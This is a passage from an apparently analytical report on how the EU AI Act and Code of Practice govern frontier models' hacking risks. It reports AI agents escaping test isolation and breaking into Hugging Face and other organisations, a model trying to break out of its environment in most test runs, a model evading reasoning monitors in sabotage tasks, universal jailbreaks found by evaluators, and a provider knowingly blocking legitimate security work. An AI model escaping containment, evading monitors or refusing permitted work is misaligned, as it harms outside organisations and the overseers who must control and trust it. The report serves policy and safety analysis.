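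The Code limits this freedom a little. A signatory must keep a log of how and why it changed its framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming a change. The AI Office can therefore compare the old tier with the new one and with the company's release dates, but it has no common scale for comparing companies. If it published reference tests for cyber offence and asked every signatory to report where its tiers fall on them, it could compare companies while letting them keep their own definitions.

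### The shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models

Full testing of every minor update would waste effort, so Appendix 2 lets a signatory compare a new model with a "safe reference model" instead. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Chapter was published in July 2025, or have been through the full procedure with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

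The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions. The signatory must not foresee a materially different scenario for the risk. The new model's scores on suitable quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases. Known differences between the models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, must not materially increase the risk. The signatory compares the models separately for each risk, so a version of Model A with extra training in chemistry might qualify for cyber offence but not for chemical weapons.

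If a model qualifies, the signatory does not need to have independent evaluators assess it before release or offer them free access to it afterwards. The signatory must still assess the model. This exemption is sensible for a smaller or slightly cheaper version of a model that experts have already tested thoroughly.

The benchmark check works badly when models reach the maximum score. Model A and its successor could both score 100% on a hacking benchmark even if the successor is far better at attacking real networks. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks and the general condition about other reasonable grounds for concern should both rule out such a test, but they depend on the signatory's willingness to look for a harder one.

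Small increases could also add up. Suppose each new version is 3% better at hacking than the last and becomes the reference for the next. After ten versions the model is about 34% better, though no single comparison showed a material change. Appendix 2 does not clearly prevent this, because a version that completed the procedure with the shortcut might count as a reference model. Comparing every version with the last one that outsiders tested in full would solve the problem.

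### Checking the estimate after release

The assessment continues once customers have the model. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring to check whether the risk could have become unacceptable. For Model A, the company might watch for malicious software that shows signs of the model's use, study breaches of its terms of use and reward people who report problems. It can then replace some of the guesses in its estimate with evidence, such as how many criminal groups try to use the model and how often they succeed.

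Unless the shortcut applies, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not take legal action against them for their findings. It normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The evaluators could test Model A on a range that did not exist when the company first tested it, or with newer tools.

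The critique of OpenAI's framework gives a reason to rely more on this stage than on testing beforehand. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. This argument is fair for models that criminals can reach only through a monitored service, but it fails for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. It is also weaker for attacks that take hours, since the first misuse a company notices may already be a serious attack.

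## What must providers do to reduce the risk of cyber-attacks?

A provider must limit the harm that people can do with its model (Article 55(1)(b)) and protect the model from theft and sabotage (Article 55(1)(d)). The two duties are easy to confuse, partly because the Code calls the measures for limiting harm "safety mitigations" (Commitment 5) and those for protecting the model "security mitigations" (Commitment 6).

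The duties are connected because most safeguards only work while the provider controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. A thief who copies the model's parameters (weights) can run it elsewhere without filters or monitoring, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests.

### Safeguards against misuse

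Under Measure 5.1, safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and suit the way the company distributes the model. Samwald and colleagues give eight examples, none of them compulsory. The most useful against cyber-attacks are:

- training the model to refuse harmful requests
- filtering and monitoring what goes into the model and what comes out
- staging access, for example by admitting only vetted users at first
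- giving other people tools to reduce the risk, such as software that finds and fixes security flaws
- removing dangerous material from the training data

A signatory's framework must outline the mitigations the company would need at each systemic risk tier. The company must also tell the AI Office how its mitigations meet Measure 5.1 and what their limitations are.

Companies usually combine several of these methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which start with refusal training. Separate programs called classifiers check for signs of misuse as people use the model, and staff look for abuse afterwards and act against those responsible. The model refuses more strictly for accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Monitoring of high-risk users also covers more context, because an attack may extend over many conversations.

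Removing dangerous training data is a less promising safeguard against hacking than against biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview comes from its strong coding and reasoning skills. A company could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that is good at finding software flaws, unless it also made the model worse at programming.

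Filtering users' requests also doesn't prevent an attack that no user asked for. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. It also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

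OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the original attack. If so, providers should use comparable safeguards inside the laboratory, and Commitment 5 applies throughout a model's life, including development. But testers sometimes have to switch safeguards off to measure a model's full hacking ability, and then they depend on the test environment to contain the model.

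Monitoring a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI told it to do so during sabotage tasks.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Security professionals often use the same techniques as criminals. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A safeguard that blocks everything useful to attackers will therefore also block much of what defenders need.

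OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for working attack code for a published flaw, which a defender might need to check that a repair has worked. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help. If the user has verified access, the model provides the code but refuses to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group after stricter checks, also runs the code on the server. The wording of the request doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack the server, so OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the user.

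Filters also produce many false alarms, because attackers send only a small share of all requests. Suppose a company receives 100,000 security-related requests, of which 100 come from attackers. Its filter blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It then stops 95 harmful requests and about 2,000 legitimate ones, so more than nineteen in twenty blocked requests are harmless. (These figures are invented, but any filter for rare misuse has this difficulty.)

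OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that their safeguards may interfere with some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with strong restrictions on cyber work, a product manager said the company was being deliberately conservative and would turn away some legitimate security work.

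The Code gives some support to companies that try to reduce risk without losing a model's benefits. In a recital, signatories recognise the value of targeted methods for doing this, and accept that these methods take more effort. Blocking too much can also increase the risk of cyber-attacks if it stops defenders from fixing flaws that attackers find with another model.

### Access for vetted users

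Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by limiting who may use their models' strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic started with Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, which gave its Mythos Preview model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had similar models, and it offered up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for the work.

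Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 new members. But finding a flaw only helps once somebody fixes it, and a joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, warned that attackers using AI might find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them.

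OpenAI gave more people access sooner. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was putting less emphasis on restricting what its models do and more on checking who uses them. The company planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to more permissive models. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

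OpenAI's restricted models have also changed. GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and not much better at hacking. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in November, describes a more capable system for finding and fixing flaws. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

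Anthropic moved towards a similar system in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and Glasswing members move to the highest:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Authorised attacks on networks, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
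| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data are banned in every tier. Anthropic normally keeps records of how members use the models to detect misuse. Members must also secure their own accounts, because a criminal who took over a penetration tester's account would get the tester's permissions.

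Providers can also help defenders without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely when users receive only a specific result, such as a suggested fix. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and report the flaws, but the customer cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an attack. This approach fits the Code's example of offering tools to other people, but it does not suit penetration testers, who need to direct the model themselves.

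All these arrangements let private companies decide who counts as a defender, and the US government takes part in some of the decisions. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so a European team that tests power grids may need American approval to use the model in full.

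Access can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic paused both models for everyone in response, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. Article 55 does not give European defenders a right to use a model. But the Code does require a signatory's framework to describe whether and how governments influence its decisions to proceed with a model, so the AI Office should be able to see how much influence the US government has.

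Restricting access is clearly a safety mitigation under the Code. Whether it also keeps a model outside the Act is a separate question.

### How well do the safeguards hold?

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", meaning attempts to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests itself, and a determined attacker will look for methods the tests don't cover.

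Outside experts give a better idea of what such an attacker could do. AISI found a "universal" jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), probably describing the same work, reported that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

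Six hours is still an improvement. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. But the UK government acknowledged in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the experts could get round the safeguards of every system they tested. All these results are for models older than Astra.

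Safeguards like these probably stop most novices, who lack the skill and patience of AISI's staff. They are a much smaller obstacle to a professional group that can spend months on an attack. An expert can also share a jailbreak with many novices before the company notices and blocks it. Refusals therefore don't remove the risk, and a company also needs to detect misuse quickly and limit what unverified users can do.

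The Code does not define "sufficiently robust". How robust a safeguard must be should depend on what happens if it fails. A safeguard that takes six hours to bypass might be enough for a model that can only attack poorly defended networks, but it looks weak for a model at OpenAI's Critical level.

### Protecting the model from theft and tampering

Under Commitment 6, a signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its security must withstand. These must include insiders, non-state groups from outside, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The glossary's benchmark for such a non-state group is ten professionals with up to €1 million to spend, who already have substantial equipment for cyber-attacks but no access to the signatory.

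This minimum is probably too low for the leading laboratories. Government hackers can spend far more than €1 million, and a model that can break into hardened networks is an obvious target for them. A company must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities when it sets the goal, so one with such a model should normally include state attackers in it.

AI may also make the minimum attacker more dangerous than the drafters imagined in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network cost a median of $168, and at that price $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 of them. The network had no live defenders, and a well-run laboratory should be a harder target. But if the ten professionals can use such models, protection that would have stopped them in 2025 may no longer be enough.

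Appendix 4 lists the security measures that a signatory must take, or replace with others that achieve the same objectives:

| Objective | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Keep intruders out of the company's network | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Prevent copying of unreleased parameters | A register of every device that stores them, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
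| Secure the software that uses the parameters | Access only for authorised people and programs, checked at least every six months; limits on how fast data can leave |
| Guard against insiders | Background checks, training, checks for tampering with training data |
| Show that the protection works | Simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, a team that responds to alarms |

The model itself can be an insider threat, so a company must isolate it, for example in a virtual machine, to reduce the risk that it copies its own parameters to another computer. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of the model.

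A company may introduce the measures gradually as a model becomes more capable. This is sensible early in training, but the company has to forecast the model's abilities well enough to have the protection ready in time.

### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption covers more models as open models improve, so a laboratory may have to guard a new model closely but be free to relax its security a year later.

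However, it is unclear which capabilities the company should compare. A model could be worse than an open one at most things but better at hacking. The commitment is meant to keep systemic risk acceptable, so the company should rely on the exemption only if its model is also weaker in the abilities that create the risk.

The reasoning for the exemption also applies better to theft than to tampering. Suppose thousands of software firms use an old model to write code. Nobody would bother to steal it, but an attacker who secretly altered it could plant flaws in all their products. Appendix 4 includes protection against sabotage, but exempt companies do not have to follow it.

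Such a company still has its duty under Article 55(1)(d), which has no exception for weaker models. The "adequate" protection the article requires may be limited for an outdated model, but if the model is widely used, that protection should at least include safeguards against tampering.

### Which safeguards remain once the weights are public?

If a company publishes a model's weights, Commitment 6 stops applying to that model because there is nothing left to steal. Commitment 5 still applies, but several of its main examples stop working:

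| Safeguard | Model on the provider's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops many harmful requests | Further training can remove it |
| Filters and monitoring | The provider controls them | Whoever runs the copy can leave them out |
| Vetting users | Possible | Impossible once anyone can download it |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Does not affect existing copies |
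| Removing dangerous training data | Lasts, but may cost useful skills | Further training may restore the skills |
| Helping defenders | Possible | Possible |

The provider of an open-weight model has to take most of its precautions before publication. It can test what the model can do with its refusals removed, and it can offer the model to defenders first. Samwald and colleagues mention keeping the parameters private "initially" as a way to stage access. After publication, the provider can still watch public forums, software collections and known malware for signs of misuse, but it can no longer stop an attacker it finds.

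Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that suit the model's release strategy and withstand attempts to retrain it. An open-weight provider can hardly meet this requirement just by training the model to refuse harmful requests. If the model is good enough at hacking and no lasting safeguard makes the risk acceptable, the provider's only practical option under the Code is not to publish the weights. Neither the Act nor the Code bans open models as such.

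### Does the EU need new rules for open models?

CEPS argued in June 2026 that the law "mostly already covers this" but that the EU lacks the means to enforce it. The Act's duties apply to foreign providers and to open models with systemic risk, but a model's weights can keep circulating regardless of the law. After DeepSeek launched its model in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights.

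CEPS thinks the EU has about six months after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one. As evidence that open models are catching up, it notes that the best closed model leads by only 3.3% on the Arena Leaderboard. That ranking measures which chat answers people prefer, so it is little guide to hacking ability. The lag in hacking ability could be longer or shorter than six months.

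The first of CEPS's two proposals is for the AI Office to test models' hacking abilities itself rather than rely on what developers report. The Commission can already demand access to models, so this needs staff and secure computers more than new legislation.

CEPS also wants the EU to impose obligations on platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the existing text is mostly sufficient, because Chapter V binds providers of models and not the sites that host them. The Digital Services Act may already help a little. It requires hosting services to act on notices of illegal content, which it defines broadly enough that a model supplied in breach of the AI Act might qualify. This will remain uncertain until a regulator or court applies the definition that way.

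Platform duties would make an unlawful model harder for ordinary businesses and less skilled criminals to find. They would not stop a determined group, which needs only one copy and can get it from another site, as CEPS recognises.

Others would require a provider to get official permission before it releases a dangerous model, much as drug companies need authorisation for a new medicine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate in 2023 that the most capable models be licensed. The AI Act does not require permission, and the EU would have to amend it to do so. A signatory must write a report on its model for the AI Office before placing it on the market, but does not have to wait for the Commission to approve the release.

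The case for authorisation is strongest for open-weight models, because a recall ordered by the Commission would come too late once thousands of people have copies. Authorisation would also require someone other than the provider to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

But if the AI Office required permits without being able to measure hacking ability, it would have to trust the provider's results, as it largely does now, or delay releases without knowing whether they were dangerous. Delays would also hurt defenders, who would wait longer for better tools while attackers used models from developers that had ignored the rule. The EU could reduce this harm by requiring permission only to publish the weights of models above a set level of hacking ability, and by letting vetted defenders use those models in the meantime. It would still need the testing capacity that CEPS says is missing, and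 would struggle to stop downloads of models released elsewhere.

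## Do the rules reach models that have not been released in the EU?

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model can attack somebody's network in that time. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. But the duties in Article 55 depend on placing a model on the EU market. A company that releases a model in the EU must have assessed its risks beforehand. If the company never releases it there, the Act probably does not apply to the model, even if somebody could use it to attack computers in Europe. Most of the dispute concerns cases in between, where a company has supplied a model only to selected partners, or where a model under test has broken into real systems.

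### What the texts say

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to companies, including foreign ones, "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Paragraph 8 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or goes into service, but "[t]esting in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Digital Omnibus did not change this wording.

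The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) separately excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A model at the research stage is therefore not legally a general-purpose AI model, so it cannot be one with systemic risk either. Article 2(8) instead exempts an activity. Only Article 2(8) contains the limit on real-world testing.

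Several other texts suggest an earlier start:

| Text | Relevant content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(b) | Systemic risks may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. | Binding |
| Article 52 | A provider must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will have high-impact capabilities. | Binding |
| Recital 110 | Systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". | Aid to interpretation |
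| Recital 114 | Providers should evaluate models "in particular prior to" first placing them on the market. | Aid to interpretation |
| Commission guidelines | The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run. | The Commission's view |
| Code of Practice | Signatories manage risks during development, including before release. | Voluntary |

These texts are mostly consistent if the duties begin at release but require earlier work. On this reading, a provider must have an adequate evaluation on the day it releases a model, so it has to test the model beforehand. A provider that abandons a model before release has no duties under Article 55.

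Tech Policy Press takes the broader view that the Act applies from pre-training onward to any model "planned for the EU market", so the Commission could intervene while the company was still building the model. Article 52 gives this view some support, because the duty to notify can arise before the model exists. But the narrower view fits the binding text better, because neither Article 2 nor Article 3(63) refers to a company's plans, which can change.

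### When does internal use count as release?

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act covers internal use in three statements that are hard to reconcile. First, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Second, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Third, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

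The third step may mean that the exception for internal processes never covers the most advanced models. Or "relevant" may mean whichever obligations apply at that stage, in which case the sentence adds little. The same recital repeats that the definition should not cover models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Because of the word "sole", which is not in Article 3(63), this exception would not cover an unreleased model that also writes the company's production software.

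Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, builds on the first step by arguing that an unreleased model becomes a system when it is given the tools and permissions it needs to do useful work inside a company. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". Once the company's staff start using the system, the model inside it counts as placed on the market under recital 97.

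The use must be "in the Union", so this argument works better for a laboratory with staff in Dublin than for one whose staff are all in San Francisco. Pistillo accepts that the meaning of that phrase is unclear. The argument also relies on a recital to extend Article 2(1), which mentions putting *systems* into service but, for *models*, mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo replies that a strict reading would oddly cover weak internal systems and leave out those built on the most capable models. That is a good reason for legislators to change the text, but a weaker one for a court to read it differently.

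Even on Pistillo's reading, research and testing before any deployment, internal or external, remain exempt. A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets "scientific" using the EU's chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at improving a product. A model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would qualify, but a laboratory's next commercial model would not. Article 2(6) is therefore unlikely to exempt models that OpenAI or Anthropic intend to sell.

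The Commission went further than Pistillo, telling MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident separately. If ordinary testing could count as placing a model on the market, Article 2(8) would exempt very little.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview on the EU market?

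Anthropic offered Mythos Preview from April 2026 only to selected organisations, as a safeguard against misuse. The rules could still apply if it had even one business customer in the EU, because Article 3(10) covers any supply of a model on the EU market in the course of business, even for free. Recital 97 also lists API access as one way of placing a model on the market.

The first partners were mainly American, but they included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which all employ engineers in Europe. If Anthropic let those engineers use Mythos Preview from European offices, there is a good case that it placed the model on the EU market. If it limited access to the United States, it probably did not. Outsiders cannot easily check which happened.

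Anthropic also offered ENISA access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The offer is weak evidence that the model was placed on the market. Even if ENISA had accepted, letting a public agency examine a model to prepare defences is hardly an ordinary commercial supply.

It is doubtful that Anthropic could rely on the exemption for research and testing, although CMS suggests it probably could if it needed to. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software, which is what a customer does with a security product. If they did this in the EU, the model was already on the market and the exemption had ended. If they did it only elsewhere, Anthropic has the simpler defence that it never supplied the model in the EU.

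CMS also asks whether the Act could still cover a model that its maker blocks in the EU if somebody used it to hack European computers. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers and deployers of AI *systems* when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", but Article 55 binds providers of *models*. The legislators also explained in recital 22 that they meant output "intended to be used in the Union", and a company that blocks European users does not intend criminals to use its model for attacks there.

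A model that has not been released in the EU is probably outside Chapter V, however dangerous it is to people there. The Commission therefore has no clear basis for demanding access to such a model, although Agence Europe reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, expected access to models to become mandatory "where necessary" from August 2026. Designating the model as one with systemic risk would also achieve little, because designation changes a model's classification but does not place it on the market.

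Anthropic could still bring Mythos Preview within the rules by releasing a related model in the EU. If that model came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission would treat both as one model, and Anthropic would have to include what it knew about Mythos Preview's hacking capabilities in its risk assessment.

### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

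Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Faisal names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. Anthropic had meant these tests to be isolated too, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner left the models with internet access.

The EU connection differs between cases. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected some of its customers in the EU, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. MLex reported a later incident in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website. Faisal does not identify the three organisations in Anthropic's cases, so it is unclear whether those cases harmed anyone in the EU.

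### The argument that the exemption holds

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks that the legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

The definitions support Scannell on this point. A company places a model on the market only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face with anything. Putting a system into service also requires someone to supply it, for its "intended purpose".

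The limit on real-world testing helps the Commission less than it first appears to. Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system*, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. This describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on real patients, and not an unplanned attack during a simulated hacking exercise. The detailed rules in Article 60 are also for systems, specifically high-risk ones.

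Anthropic's cases are slightly harder to exempt. In ordinary language, a test connected to the live internet takes place in real-world conditions, even if the staff believe otherwise. But the test must also meet the rest of the definition of real-world testing, and Anthropic was not trying out a system on real organisations.

### The argument that an escape ends the exemption

The Commission thinks the effects of an escape can make the Act apply to an unreleased model. An official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said this changes if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

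Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, holds a similar view. He told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world.

This position has a sensible purpose. Exempting research is easier to justify when the public is not exposed to it, and the legislators did not extend the exemption to real-world testing, where people are exposed. An accidental exposure can be just as harmful as a planned one, and the company is usually less prepared for it.

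But a court could accept all of that and still find no breach of Article 55, because ending the exemption in Article 2(8) would not make an unreleased model a "general-purpose AI model" under Article 3(63). The Commission would also have to argue that the model reached the market by escaping, and affecting a market is different from supplying something to it. Similarly, a laboratory may be liable for the harm caused by an escaped virus without having launched the virus as a product.

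In *Intel* (case C-413/14 P, 2017), the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad that will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The legislators did not write a similar rule into the AI Act. They listed the companies and activities it covers, and the only activity listed for models is placing them on the EU market.

### Models that were already on sale

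The Commission has a better argument about the released models. Article 2(8) exempts testing "prior to" a model's release, so it does not exempt later tests of a model that customers are already using. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, its duties for that model applied during the July test. The same reasoning applies to Opus 4.7, and to Mythos 5 if Anthropic had supplied it to anyone in the EU.

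OpenAI could reply that it had never released the version it was testing, which had some safeguards switched off. That argument would be weak, because such versions generally count as part of the same model under both the Commission's guidelines and the Code's glossary.

On this approach, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed and reduced the risks from developing and using a model already on sale, including the risk that it would attack an outsider during a test. The Commission would not need to show that anything "entered the market" by escaping. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a similar theory from a Bloomberg report, in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

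OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, under which they may continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The Code cannot extend the Act to models that the Act excludes. But a company that uses the Code to prove that it complies with the Act would find it awkward to argue that what happens during development is outside the Commission's authority.

The theory has limits. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission would have to separate what the released model did from what the unreleased one did, which may be difficult if their agents worked together. It would also have to show that OpenAI mishandled a *systemic* risk. The attack itself was too small to qualify, so the Commission could use it only as evidence of what a similar failure could do. The theory also does not cover the worst case, in which a model from a new pre-training run, far more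 capable than anything on sale, escapes before its maker has released any version of it.

The date of the attack causes another difficulty. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the incident came days before the Commission gained its power to fine providers. But the duties already applied in July, and a company that still had not corrected its risk assessment in August would be in a weaker position than one that had.

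### Does the Act need amending?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape. He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible, and said its promise to look at each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty." He thinks the risk arises once the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it.

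Scannell considers the Act insufficient to regulate frontier models, especially on cybersecurity. Tech Policy Press calls for future revisions of the Act to require official authorisation before a model with systemic risk reaches the market. That would give the AI Office a say over releases, but it would not have prevented the July incidents, because OpenAI was not asking to release anything.

Legislators can regulate internal use directly, as California did in SB 53. Pistillo points out that the law requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. Arnold and Llerena want incident-reporting laws in the United States to give governments more information about models that are not public.

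The EU could adopt such a rule without regulating every university experiment. For example, it could require any company with at least one systemic-risk model on the EU market to contain and assess its unreleased models above the same compute threshold. This would cover OpenAI and Anthropic. It would miss a laboratory with no business in the EU, but the EU would struggle to enforce a fine against such a company anyway.

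Until then, other laws still apply. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to comply with "applicable Union law", which includes the rules on personal data. The EU's directive on attacks against information systems concerns *intentional* attacks, so it probably does not apply if nobody at OpenAI intended its models to hack Hugging Face. Hugging Face might still be able to sue for negligence under national law. A successful claim would compensate it for past harm but would not require anyone to test the next model more safely.

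### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) puts much of what states do with hacking tools outside the Act. It protects member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private contractor runs them.

The exclusion also covers AI systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a foreign army used its own AI system to attack a European power grid, the AI Act would probably not apply to the system, although the attack might well violate international law.

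However, these exclusions refer only to *systems*, not general-purpose models, so a laboratory that sells a model in the EU must still consider state hackers when it assesses the model's risks. It is less clear whether the rules apply to a model built for one army and never sold to anyone else. If the army is outside the EU, nobody has placed the model on the EU market. If the army belongs to a member state, the protection for national security powers would probably prevent the Commission from intervening.

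## What happens after a model is involved in a cyber-attack?

The provider of a model with systemic risk must report a "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures (Article 55(1)(c)). The Commission can then demand information, test the model, order the provider to reduce the risk, and impose fines. By early December 2026 it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations, but there was no public sign of a formal evaluation, an order or a fine.

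### What counts as a serious incident?

Under Article 3(49), a malfunction or other incident involving an AI *system* is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
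- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition of "serious incident" mentions systems because the legislators also use it in Article 73, the reporting rule for high-risk AI systems. The reporting duty in Article 55 would have no effect if a model by itself could never have a serious incident, as a company could argue. A model also needs other software around it to attack a network, so an attack would involve a system anyway.

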